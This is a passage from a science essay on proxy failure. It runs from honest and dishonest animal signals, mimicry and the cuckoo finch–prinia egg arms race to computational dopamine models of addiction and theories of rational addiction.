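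Converted colour carries information, particularly about parasites, where the two kinds of pigment differ clearly, but across all measures combined, the interval for that difference includes zero. The figure for reproduction and parenting in birds with converted pigments comes from only three species.

The correlations are also modest. A value of 0.26 means that colour accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in measured quality. *What Does Carotenoid-Dependent Coloration Tell?* (Simons, Cohen and Verhulst, 2012), an earlier and broader analysis of 357 estimates from 88 species, found a correlation of 0.17 between colour and one common test of immune response, or about 3 per cent of the variation. The correlations may be weak partly because a single blood test or parasite count is itself a rough proxy for a bird's quality. A female that can easily compare many males might still benefit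 from a clue this weak.

### Colour without more pigment

McCoy and Haig imagined red birds whose feathers looked redder without any extra pigment, and real birds like this exist. McCoy, Shultz and colleagues (2021), in *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers*, examined one male and one female museum specimen of each of ten kinds of *Ramphocelus* tanager. The males' colours were significantly more saturated, but the two sexes had similar carotenoids, with an estimated female-to-male ratio of 0.95.

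Most males had wider barbs (the branches that grow from a feather's central shaft) than the females of their species. In an optical simulation, 74 per cent more light passed through the centre of a typical male barb than through a female one. More light meets the same amount of pigment, which makes the colour richer. Males also had tilted barbules, the smaller branches on each barb. Tilting them steeply cut simulated surface reflection from about 4 per cent to 0.5 per cent, producing a very deep black that can make neighbouring colours look brighter.

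Price-Waldman, Ali and colleagues (2025) report in *Hidden white and black feather layers enhance plumage coloration in tanagers* that another group of tanagers achieves a similar effect in a different way. Male *Tangara* tanagers have a hidden white layer under their red and yellow plumage that reflects light back through the pigment. In three of the six carotenoid-coloured patches the researchers studied closely, females had a black layer instead. When the researchers put yellow barbs from both sexes on the same black background, their model of bird vision predicted that birds could not tell them apart. Most of the visible difference between the sexes came from the hidden layer. Many distantly related songbirds have similar white layers.

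These findings undermine the assumption that a brighter bird must have more pigment, but they don't yet show that any bird is cheating. McCoy and colleagues propose that the structures amplify colour without being linked to quality, but they compared males with females, whereas a female chooses among males. The structures make colour less informative only if they vary among males for reasons unrelated to health. The structures could themselves be signs of quality, although Price-Waldman and colleagues cite an experiment on American goldfinches that found no link between the white structures and food supply. The tanager study was also exploratory, and it measured the strength of a chemical signal, which is an imperfect guide to the amount of pigment.

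### Fiddler crabs that bluff

Fiddler crabs are a better example of dishonesty. A male has one enormous claw, which he waves at females and uses to threaten and fight rivals. If he loses it, he can grow another, and in some species the replacement is weaker but still looks intimidating. Patricia Backwell and colleagues described this as dishonest signalling in 2000, and Penn and Számadó list that study among those that contradict the view that signals are usually honest.

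The bluff can survive because a rival has to risk a fight to find out whether a claw is strong. If most large claws are strong, the rival may do better to back down. Claw size can therefore remain a useful signal on average even though some males bluff. If bluffers became common enough, rivals would do better to test claws.

Even when a fiddler crab's claw is an honest signal, its cost is uncertain. *Fiddler crab claws work as a deflection antipredator defence* (2025) finds that the claw's colour can attract a predator's attention and so reduce fatal attacks on the body. A conspicuous ornament that looks like a burden may help its owner survive, a kind of benefit the 2023 model allows for.

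### The peacock's train

The evidence on Zahavi's example, the peacock's train, is mixed, both on how much the train burdens males and on whether peahens care about it. Számadó and colleagues cite studies finding that the train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. Stronger males may grow longer trains, so fast take-offs don't prove that the train is no burden. But they fit the idea that an honest signal can place little burden on the males that send it.

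Peahens' preferences are harder to establish. In 1991 Marion Petrie and colleagues found that males with more eyespots on their trains mated more often, and in 1994 Petrie reported that the chicks of more ornamented males grew and survived better. But in 2008, after watching a free-ranging population in Japan for seven years, Mariko Takahashi and colleagues reported no preference for more elaborate trains. Roslyn Dakin and Robert Montgomerie found in 2011 that removing many of a male's eyespots reduced his mating success, but that natural variation in eyespot number among most males did not predict it. This may partly reconcile the earlier results. Perhaps peahens use the train as a minimum requirement, rejecting the few males whose trains are obviously damaged and choosing among the rest by something else.

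### Do ornaments have to signal anything?

The ornithologist Richard Prum argues in *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017) that biologists are too quick to assume that ornaments indicate quality. Because mathematical models from the 1980s confirmed that Fisherian runaway is possible, he wants arbitrary beauty to be the default explanation. Biologists who think a particular ornament signals health would then have to show that it does.

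Adaptationists, who expect natural selection to have given preferences a use, reply that a choosy female needs some benefit to offset the days she spends comparing males or the danger of the ornament her sons inherit. Attractive sons are one such benefit, but Penn and Számadó note that runaway selection by itself does not explain why females began to prefer showy males, or why they have not evolved preferences that would do more for their chicks' survival. Adaptationists can also point to converted carotenoids, which are correlated with parasite resistance.

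The carotenoid results give some support to each side. Converted pigments are related to quality, while unconverted ones show no clear relation to it, as Prum would expect of many ornaments. Both explanations can also be true of the same ornament, since a female who picks a healthy male with a tail that other females prefer may have sons who are both healthy and attractive. Penn and Számadó agree that the two processes are not mutually exclusive.

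The dispute matters for proxy failure because a train that never revealed anything about health is not a corrupted measure of it. Biologists would need evidence that the train used to be more informative before calling it corrupted.

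## Animal signals exploited by exaggeration, mimicry and outside parties

A *supernormal stimulus* is an altered version of a natural stimulus that provokes a stronger response than the original. For example, herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. In 1950 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even faster at a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip.

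In proxy-failure terms, the chick is a regulator, its goal is food, and its proxy for a feeding parent is some combination of redness, thinness and contrast. A parent's bill is normally the best match for that combination in a nest, but the rod matches it better and provides no food. Whether this is proxy failure in the same sense as the Hanoi bounty depends on how the misleading object came to exist.

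### Gull chicks and the red rod

Tinbergen's best-known gull experiment tested the colour of the spot. In the data he published in 1948, chicks pecked more at a model head with a black spot than at one with a red spot, although people often cite the experiment as evidence that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures to allow for this.

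Six decades later, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-spotted model more often than the others, it again did not rank first, and the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately. When they showed every model equally often, the red-spotted model ranked first and the others kept their order. Tinbergen's correction was therefore roughly right, although he had described an experiment he never ran. Ten Cate also wrote a companion essay on how Tinbergen's account changed over the years and whether his expectations influenced it (abstract posted by the blogger Machteld, 2013).

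The reason chicks respond more strongly to a rod than to a bill is less clear. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a chick crouching in the nest sees the bill from below, which makes the red spot look longer. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this on newly hatched chicks and found little support for it. Chicks of several gull species whose adults have no spot also respond supernormally. The rod may appeal to inborn food preferences, since chicks in the experiments chose food that shared its colour, thinness or stripes. But the experiments could not rule out that the response is a useless by-product of the chicks' nervous system.

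Exaggerated signals don't always work. Biologists have described the wide gapes and intense calls of young cuckoos as supernormal, which would help explain why much smaller birds feed them. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played common cuckoo nestlings' calls to barn swallows, which rarely raise cuckoos, the swallows did not bring more food, and males brought less.

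### Peak shift

Through *peak shift*, animals can also learn a preference for something more extreme than they have experienced. A pigeon that learns to peck at a light of one colour for food will also peck at similar colours, but less as the difference grows. If it then learns not to peck at a neighbouring colour, its strongest response can move away from that colour, to one that never brought food.

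*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* explains the effect with two overlapping bell curves, one of excitation around the rewarded colour and one of inhibition around the punished colour. The pigeon's response depends on the difference between them. The table uses invented numbers for five lights in order of colour.

| | A | B | C (rewarded) | D (punished) | E |
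|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 5 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Inhibition | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Net response | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

C still has the strongest association with food, but it is so close to D that it is also strongly inhibited. B is inhibited less, so it draws the strongest response overall. The effect can be slight. In an experiment described in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees visited an untrained stimulus next to the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one.

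Peak shift could matter for courtship if young birds learn what a mate looks like from their parents and end up preferring an exaggerated version. It can't explain the behaviour of newly hatched gulls, which have had no training. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers nevertheless consider peak shift and supernormal responses essentially the same phenomenon. Natural selection might leave inborn preferences similarly lopsided, because it can correct an animal's responses only to things the species encounters.

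### Preferences older than the trait

A new signal can succeed by appealing to a preference that animals had before the signal existed, which biologists call *sensory exploitation*. Male túngara frogs, for example, add a short suffix to their mating call. Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand found in 1993 that females of a related species also prefer calls with the suffix, although their own males never make it. They concluded that the preference was older than the suffix.

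Alexandra Basolo had reported a similar result in fish in 1990. Male swordtails have a long extension of the tail fin, and female platyfish, whose own males lack one, preferred males with artificial swords. This preference may have existed before swords evolved, or it may be left over from ancestors that had swords and lost them, like the aesthetic residue that McCoy and Haig describe. Basolo later found the same preference in a swordless fish from a related genus, which makes the first explanation more likely.

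A signal that begins as exploitation can become informative. Male bowerbirds decorate their bowers with objects in the colours of common foods, which may first have attracted females that were looking for food. Ross-Smith points out that once females choose between bowers, the quality of a bower may begin to indicate the quality of its builder. Cockroach courtship may have evolved in a similar way. Females that are producing eggs are hungry for sugar, and courting males offer them a sugary secretion from a gland. *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches* interprets the gift as exploitation of the females' taste for sugar, but also reports that the secretion depends on how well nourished the male is.

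These cases complicate Prum's proposal that Fisherian runaway should be the default explanation for ornaments. *Endless forms of sexual selection* quotes a rival view that biologists should start with sensory bias, because it can produce elaborate signals without a runaway process.

### Which cases have an optimiser?

An extremal failure results from optimisation, so one test for it is whether the misleading object would still exist if animals ignored it.

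In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The males fly, while the females stay on the ground, as Scientific American's *IgNobel prize winner the beetle and the beer bottle* explains. Gwynne and Rentz then put four bottles on open ground. According to their results, quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males in all mounted the bottles and stayed until the researchers removed them. One male kept hold of a bottle while ants were biting him.

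Brewers didn't design the bottles to attract beetles, so this is an open failure. The beetles' environment changed, and their rule for finding a mate no longer fitted it. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* calls such mistakes *evolutionary traps*. Other examples include turtles and seabirds eating plastic waste that resembles their prey. Evolutionary traps can be as deadly as arms races, but they don't become more attractive because animals fall for them.

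The red rod is a borderline case. Tinbergen's team altered model heads feature by feature, recorded which versions chicks pecked most, and used those responses to arrive at the rod. It is therefore reasonable to call the rod an extremal failure, but one that experimenters created, since no gull gains by making redder rods.

Sexual selection optimised the frogs' calls and the swordtails' swords, because males with the attractive trait had more young. But if the females' preference never tracked male quality, this is not a proxy failure, and neither is a peacock's train if it is arbitrary. The cockroach's gift is closer to a proxy failure, because a taste for sugar helps females find food and males exploit that taste to get matings. The female still gets some food, though, so her proxy has not failed completely.

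### Mimics and their models

*Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?* notes that a signal can exploit a perceptual bias without resembling anything in particular. A mimic, however, has to resemble a specific model, and its success depends on how animals respond to that model. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species looks like one that predators avoid. Many hoverflies, for example, have the yellow and black stripes of wasps.

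For a bird, the stripes are a proxy for a sting. Suppose that eating a hoverfly is worth *b*, attacking a wasp costs *c*, and a share *p* of striped insects are harmless. Attacking a striped insect pays on average only if

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c/(b + c)

If a sting harms a bird as much as four meals benefit it, the bird should avoid striped insects until more than 80 per cent of them are harmless. If a sting does only as much harm as a quarter of a meal does good, the threshold is 20 per cent. A proxy can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth following if ignoring it is dangerous enough. As mimics become more common, birds have more reason to attack striped insects, so stripes protect mimics less, which limits the spread of mimicry. Wasps also suffer from these attacks, so selection favours wasps that look different from their mimics.

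Other mimics attract their victims. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes with which females of other species answer males, then eat the males that approach. *The Role of Sexual Selection in the Evolution of Chemical Signals* describes orchids that trick male insects into pollinating them by imitating the sex pheromones of females. Males cannot protect themselves by ignoring all such signals, because they would then never find a mate.

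The botanist Nikolai Vavilov studied mimicry in which people are the regulators. Farmers pull up plants that look like weeds, so the weeds that look most like the crop survive to set seed. Some barnyard grasses in rice fields have come to resemble rice for this reason. Weeding selects for the resemblance without any intent to deceive on the plants' part. Vavilov thought that rye began as a weed in fields of older cereals and became a crop itself, in which case farmers eventually gained a new food because they failed to recognise a weed.

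### An arms race over eggs

Most of these contests have left no dated record, but in southern Zambia a collector kept the eggs of two small birds, the cuckoo finch and the tawny-flanked prinia, from 1969 onwards. Cuckoo finches lay in prinias' nests, and attempt it in at least 19 per cent of them. Prinias use an egg's resemblance to the rest of the clutch as a proxy for whether it is their own, and remove eggs that look too different.

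Each female prinia lays only one type of egg, but the types range from white and blue to olive and brick red. Cuckoo finches lay varied eggs too, but they don't choose nests where their eggs will match, so they lose many of them.

*Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2012) used a model of bird vision to compare the colours of old and modern eggs of the prinia and its brood parasite, the cuckoo finch. The old eggs were mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, and the modern ones were from 2007 to 2009. Both species' eggs had become much more diverse in colour. After correction for sample size, the modern eggs took up nearly four times the volume of colour space (a map of the colours that birds can distinguish). Olive prinia eggs had become especially common, and the predominant colour of the cuckoo finch eggs had changed from red to blue.

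If cuckoo finches are evolving to follow prinias, their eggs should best match prinia eggs from the same period. Old prinia eggs were clearly closer in colour to old cuckoo finch eggs than to modern ones. Modern prinia eggs were closer to modern cuckoo finch eggs than to old ones, but the difference was small and was statistically significant in only 26 per cent of the reduced samples that Spottiswoode and Stevens drew to check it. The two species also matched each other better in the past, which suggests that prinias have been diversifying faster than cuckoo finches. Cuckoo finches had become better at matching the contrast of the markings on prinia eggs but worse at matching the size of those markings.

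In *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023) studied the complexity of the markings on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias are more likely to reject eggs that differ in complexity from their own. Selection should therefore favour greater complexity in both species, since it helps cuckoo finches match prinia eggs and helps prinias tell the eggs apart. Complexity did increase, by an estimated 0.5 per cent a year.

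The increase gave the cuckoo finches no detectable advantage. Every prinia egg has fine scribbles that cuckoo finch eggs lack, so researchers could tell the species apart and test how much complexity alone reveals. A statistical classifier that used only complexity identified the species correctly for 72 per cent of the old eggs and 70 per cent of the recent ones. Complexity, the proxy, had increased without becoming noticeably less informative. The best estimate is that the cuckoo finches' patterns were gaining complexity faster, so they may still be catching up slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

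Both studies are correlational. Dixit and colleagues consider predation and climate as other explanations for the change in markings and find neither likely. The main predators at the site are snakes, which hunt mostly by smell and heat, and a warming climate should favour plainer eggs because dark markings absorb heat.

This is better evidence of a treadmill than the hormones of human pregnancy. The eggs are dated, the conflict between the two species is certain, and experiments have shown that prinias use colour and pattern to decide which eggs to reject. But we can't tell from comparing two periods how many rounds took place between them. Prinias also revise the proxy in an unusual way, changing the standard by changing their own eggs.

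Hosts are also protected by variation between females' eggs. African cuckoos lay almost perfect imitations of fork-tailed drongo eggs, but *When perfection isn't enough* explains that the drongos have not necessarily lost the arms race, because an egg that perfectly copies one female's eggs will look wrong in many other nests. The zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, lays eggs of six types that people can tell apart, according to *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*. If the six types were equally common and cuckoo finches laid at random, five out of six parasitic eggs would end up in a nest of the wrong type.

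### Sweeteners and the question of whose goal counts

Cuckoo finches benefit from a rule that prinias use to protect their own young. The biologist Milind Watve calls this *proxy exploitation* and applies the term to academia, where an outside party such as a journal publisher can profit from the measures used to judge researchers. John and colleagues use a different term, *proxy appropriation*, for cases in which a higher level of the same system benefits from a proxy failure at a lower level. Their main example is the artificial sweetener aspartame.

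Sugar molecules bind to receptors on the tongue, and the resulting signal contributes to the brain's estimate of a food's value. Sweetness is therefore a proxy for nutritional value. Aspartame binds to the same receptors and is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so 0.2 grams can replace 40 grams of sugar in a drink and remove roughly 160 kilocalories. Companies sell aspartame because people respond to it, whereas beer bottles in the Australian bush attract beetles by accident. Sweetness then fails as a guide to energy, but this failure is useful to the many people who choose aspartame because it tastes sweet and has almost no calories.

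The receptors' apparent goal of finding energy is itself only a means to survival. When food was scarce, finding energy usually helped survival. Where sugar is cheap and plentiful, eating more of it can damage health, so energy was already a poor proxy for survival before aspartame-sweetened drinks existed. By separating sweetness from energy, a sweetener may bring the drinker closer to the goal that the taste for sugar originally served. This won't happen if people make up the missing calories at their next meal, and John and colleagues acknowledge that excessive use of sweeteners also has problems.

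John and colleagues also apply the term appropriation to companies that profit from addictive eating. They regard consumers as parts of a market, which makes the company's profit a higher-level goal. But a customer isn't part of a company in the way that a taste receptor is part of a person, so exploitation seems a clearer term. A diet drink can involve either process. Someone who successfully uses it to cut calories has appropriated a failure of taste. If a craving keeps someone buying a drink they are trying to give up, the manufacturer is exploiting that craving, as sellers of addictive drugs exploit stronger ones.

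Asking whether customers got what they wanted doesn't always distinguish the two. John and colleagues describe a long dispute among economists over whether advertising informs people about products that suit their existing tastes or changes those tastes. If an advertisement persuades someone to want a drink, buying the drink satisfies a goal that the seller helped to create.

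## Dopamine as a proxy for value, and addiction as its failure

When someone keeps buying a drink they are trying to give up, their brain ranks the drink above things they say matter more to them. John and colleagues treat such rankings as proxy failure inside one person. Dopamine, a chemical that neurons release to influence one another, helps set the brain's estimate of each action's value. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine, which can make an action seem valuable whether or not it benefits the person.

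### Regulator and agents inside the brain

Here, the regulator is the circuit that ranks possible actions. It links the prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain). The agents are neural representations of stimuli and actions, such as eating lunch or lighting a cigarette, which compete for limited attention, time and energy. Feedback strengthens whichever representations come with more dopamine.

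John and colleagues list both dopamine signals and the strengths of the connections between neurons as the proxy. The connections store an estimate of an action's value, and bursts of dopamine revise that estimate. A drug that distorts the revisions can therefore leave an error in the estimate that lasts long after the drug has worn off.

### Reward prediction error

The most influential theory of dopamine holds that these bursts signal *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's team found that dopamine neurons fired when a reward was a surprise, but not when a cue had predicted it. Read Montague and colleagues recognised in 1996 that this matched a quantity in temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists use to train programs:

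δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and V is the future reward the learner expects from a situation. The learner has moved from situation *s* to situation *s′*. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the learner raises V(s) by a fraction of δ called the learning rate.

*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) uses a soda machine as an example. If the machine gives you two sodas for the price of one, δ is positive and you will be more eager to use it again. If it gives you nothing, δ is negative. If it gives you the one soda you paid for, δ is zero, so you have nothing to learn even though you still enjoy the soda.

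This kind of learning corrects itself. Suppose a cue is always followed by a reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first error is 1, so the cue's value rises to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. The value approaches 1 and then stops rising, no matter how many more rewards follow.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that dopamine, which people often describe as a pleasure chemical, can change without a change in pleasure. They altered dopamine and opioid signals in rats and watched the animals' facial expressions. As Redish recounts, changes in dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour, but not how much the rats appeared to enjoy it. Changes in opioid signals did affect the signs of enjoyment. Berridge and Robinson called the process affected by dopamine "wanting" and the one affected by opioids "liking". Studies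 of electrical brain stimulation in people also support this distinction, since the stimulation that people most wanted to repeat was not always the most pleasant.

Dopamine is therefore a proxy for what is worth pursuing. This could explain why some people increasingly crave a drug without enjoying it more, though the explanation may not apply equally to every drug. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* reviews evidence from people and animals that the setting in which drugs are taken affects the appeal of heroin and cocaine in opposite ways. It also argues that research on heroin undermines the idea that dopamine determines how much people want every addictive drug.

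### A surge that learning cannot cancel

In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled what might happen if a drug produced its own burst of dopamine. The model adds a surge, D, to the prediction error and doesn't let the error fall below D:

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

Each dose registers as better than expected, however high the drug's value already is. The table compares a natural reward of 1 with a drug that provides the same reward and a dopamine surge of 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and nothing follows either reward.

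| Times experienced | Value of natural reward | Value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.34 |

Each dose adds at least 0.1 to the drug's value, so the value grows without limit. This growth depends on the floor under the error. If the surge were added to the reward instead, the value would settle at 2, and the drug would behave like a natural reward of twice the size.

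Redish's simulated agent chooses between actions in proportion to their values. With the numbers above, it would choose the drug over food worth 1 about 57 per cent of the time after 10 doses and 91 per cent after 100. If the food were worth 10, the agent would choose the drug only about half the time after 100 doses. Redish suggests that this is why vouchers for staying off cocaine help some patients, and predicts that they will work best early on. The paper's simulations used a much smaller surge, 0.025 for a reward of 1, so addiction took hundreds of choices to develop.

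Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain would grow without bound. In another version of the model, each dose made dopamine 1 per cent less effective. Values then stayed finite, and the behaviour was similar.

### Blocking and the double response

The model makes the unusual prediction that cocaine should prevent *blocking*. Normally, if an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the animal learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. With cocaine as the reward, the dopamine surge should produce an error every time, so the animal should learn about the light as well.

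Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. This is strong evidence against the claim that the error can never reach zero, at least in the conditions they tested.

The model did better with its prediction that, after training, a drug should produce dopamine both at the cue and when the drug arrives, whereas a natural reward produces it only at the cue. Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found this double response in rats trained with cocaine. *Disordered gambling* describes tests in humans as more equivocal. The double response and blocking are hard to reconcile in the original model, because if the dopamine released by the drug taught the brain as the model assumes, a second cue should have gained value from it.

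Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, keep the surge but remove the infinite values. They assume that the brain evaluates an action at several levels, from abstract plans down to detailed movements, and that each level learns partly from the one above. The drug adds a fixed amount to the action's value at each step down. Suppose taking a drug brings a reward of 10 and then a punishment of 16, so the most abstract level values it at −6. If the drug adds 4 per step, the next three levels value it at −2, 2 and 6. The person knows that taking the drug is a mistake, but their habits favour it. Since the error at each level eventually falls to zero, the model also allows blocking.

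### Rats that prefer saccharin or company

*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* points out that in many addiction experiments, an animal can only take the drug or go without. Such experiments show that a drug is rewarding, but researchers have to offer an alternative to find out whether it distorts the animal's priorities.

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats a daily series of eight choices between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Ninety-four per cent of the rats preferred saccharin. Raising the cocaine dose sixfold didn't change the preference, nor did delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. Rats also preferred sugar to cocaine, so saccharin's lack of calories didn't explain the result. In a follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value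 Ladder of Rats*, researchers required up to 16 times as many lever presses for sweet water as for cocaine to find the point at which rats chose the two equally often. They also concluded that most rats value cocaine less than sweet water.

Redish's model allows a large enough alternative reward to beat a drug, so a preference for saccharin over cocaine doesn't refute it. The results for heavy users are harder for the model to explain. Lenoir and colleagues gave 11 rats six hours of access to cocaine a day for three weeks, and the rats' average intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day. If each dose had kept adding to cocaine's value, at least some of these rats should have come to prefer it to saccharin, but none did.

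Marco Venniro and colleagues found something similar with company. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), rats that could press a lever to spend time with another rat stopped taking drugs, regardless of the type of drug, the dose or how addicted they seemed. The effect was weaker if the company came after a delay or with a punishment. The rats that gave up methamphetamine for company also avoided the increased craving that often follows abstinence. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that rats forced to abstain pressed the drug lever more on days 15 and 45 than on day 1, while those that had chosen company did not.

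These findings suggest that, for most rats, addictive drugs do not override every other reward. They are still consistent with a minority of rats being vulnerable, and with proxy failure in animals that lack a better alternative. People's circumstances may also resemble the harder versions of the experiment, because many alternatives to drugs, such as a career or a repaired friendship, take a long time to become rewarding.

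### Disputes over what dopamine signals

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues challenged the prediction-error theory. They proposed that dopamine helps animals look back from an important event to identify its cause. In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times without any cue. Prediction errors should not grow as mice get used to this, but the dopamine response did.

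Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the prediction-error account in 2025. They gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of an odour and a reward. The dopamine response to the odour shrank if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another cue came before them. Temporal-difference learning could explain both results if the model also represented the time between trials, whereas Jeong's model could not. But in 2026 Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues reported that mice needed about a tenth as many pairings to learn when rewards were ten times as far apart. The usual models, which learn a fixed fraction of the error on each trial, don't predict this.

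If Jeong and colleagues are right, dopamine is a proxy for whether an event is worth explaining, and Redish's equation is wrong. Addiction could still be a proxy failure, because a drug that releases dopamine would make the events leading up to it seem more important than they are. John and colleagues' general account depends less on exactly what dopamine signals than Redish's model does.

### Is addiction a habit?

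Theories of addiction as habit hold that people start taking a drug for its effects but eventually take it automatically in response to cues. The standard test is to make a reward worthless and see whether the person or animal keeps working for it. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a test of this kind, in which 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 healthy volunteers learned to earn points or avoid electric shocks. Karen Ersche and colleagues, who ran the study, reported in 2016 that the cocaine users were more likely to keep responding after the points lost their value, but did not show a stronger habit of avoiding shocks.

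Another kind of dopamine signal may support habits. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum, a region of the basal ganglia, tracks how unexpected an action is rather than how rewarding. They argue that this reinforces whatever an animal does often. Such a signal is a proxy for frequency and could preserve a habit that no longer has value.

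But getting drugs often takes planning. In 2018 Bryan Singer and colleagues made rats solve a new puzzle each day to get cocaine, so they couldn't rely on a fixed routine. The rats still developed signs of addiction. Lee Hogarth argued in 2020 that the evidence that habit drives addiction in humans is weak, and that people mostly take drugs deliberately, often to relieve distress. If so, addiction doesn't require a habit, and the main error is in how much value a person expects from the drug.

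### Does tolerance amount to a treadmill?

Regular users of many drugs need increasing doses to get the same effect, because the brain becomes less sensitive when a drug floods its receptors. This looks like the escalation of a proxy treadmill, in which agents exceed a standard and the regulator raises it.

The resemblance is only partial, because lower sensitivity doesn't make the proxy a better guide to which actions are good. Suppose food produces a signal of 1 and a drug produces a signal of 4. If the brain halves its sensitivity to both, the signals become 0.5 and 2, and the drug still ranks first by the same ratio. If the user then doubles the dose to overcome this tolerance, the drug's signal returns to 4 while food's stays at 0.5. John and colleagues likewise note that activities unrelated to the drug lose value.

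Tolerance is also a response to the amount of a chemical, not to evidence that the chemical has become a poor guide. Some drug-taking is an attempt to keep a steady level of the drug in the body. Redish's 2021 chapter describes models in which rats press a lever whenever the cocaine in their bodies falls below a set point, so they press more often if each dose is smaller.

Evolution may provide a better example of a regulator revising its standard. In a commentary on the 2024 article, George Ainslie points to a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. If the gene spread because of drinking, its spread would count as a countermeasure that takes many generations.

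### Rational addiction

Some economists deny that addiction is a failure. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published a model in which addicts maximise their satisfaction over time. In the model, the more of a drug people have taken, the more they value the next dose. They may foresee the harm but continue because quitting hurts now and its benefits come later. John and colleagues object that if whatever people choose counts as what they prefer, the theory rules out proxy failure by assumption.

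The model does make testable predictions, though, such as that people will smoke less today if they know cigarettes will cost more next year. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found in 2001 that smokers did respond to tax rises that had been announced but not yet introduced. However, they also showed that people who plan ahead but lack self-control would respond in the same way, so evidence of foresight is not enough to establish that addiction is rational.

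Redish proposed instead to test whether experienced users become less sensitive to price, as they should if drugs keep gaining value with use. Redish argues that the theory of rational addiction doesn't predict this. But willingness to pay or endure a lot for something can't define addiction. Redish's later chapter gives the example of Kerri Strug, who became famous for performing an Olympic vault on a sprained ankle in 1996.

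### Ainslie's test of temporary preference

Ainslie proposes a way to tell a hijacked preference from an ordinary one. A reward has hijacked someone if they prefer it only temporarily, while a goal is something they still want after such preferences have passed. One source of temporary preference is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly:

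value = A ÷ (1 + kd)

A is the size of the reward, d is the delay, and k measures impatience. Suppose a night of drinking is worth 50 and staying sober is worth 100, but the benefit of sobriety arrives ten days later. Let k be 1 per day. A month beforehand, drinking is worth 1.6 and sobriety 2.4, so the person plans to stay sober. On the night, drinking is worth 50 and sobriety 9.1. Becker and Murphy's model uses exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion, so the ranking of the two options never reverses. Ainslie adds that a sudden appetite can cause a similar reversal, since people often don't anticipate how much they will want something once it is in front of them.

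This test has advantages over using evolutionary fitness as the goal. Birth control reduces the number of children people have, but a couple who consistently want to use it have not suffered a proxy failure in their own terms. The test also covers gambling, which is a problem for Redish's model because a slot machine delivers no drug and so no pharmacological surge. However, the test identifies conflict within a person better than it identifies harm. It implies that a person who steadily prefers heroin to everything else has not been hijacked, even if heroin is killing them, and it could count ordinary procrastination as a hijacking.

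Ainslie also argues that beliefs can be rewarding in themselves. A person may value a painting because they believe Matisse painted it, and the belief can persist because it is satisfying and distinctive, even if it predicts nothing. Such proxies can become goals in their own right. John and colleagues agree, and compare this to how some people come to pursue money for its own sake.

### Markets for addictive goods

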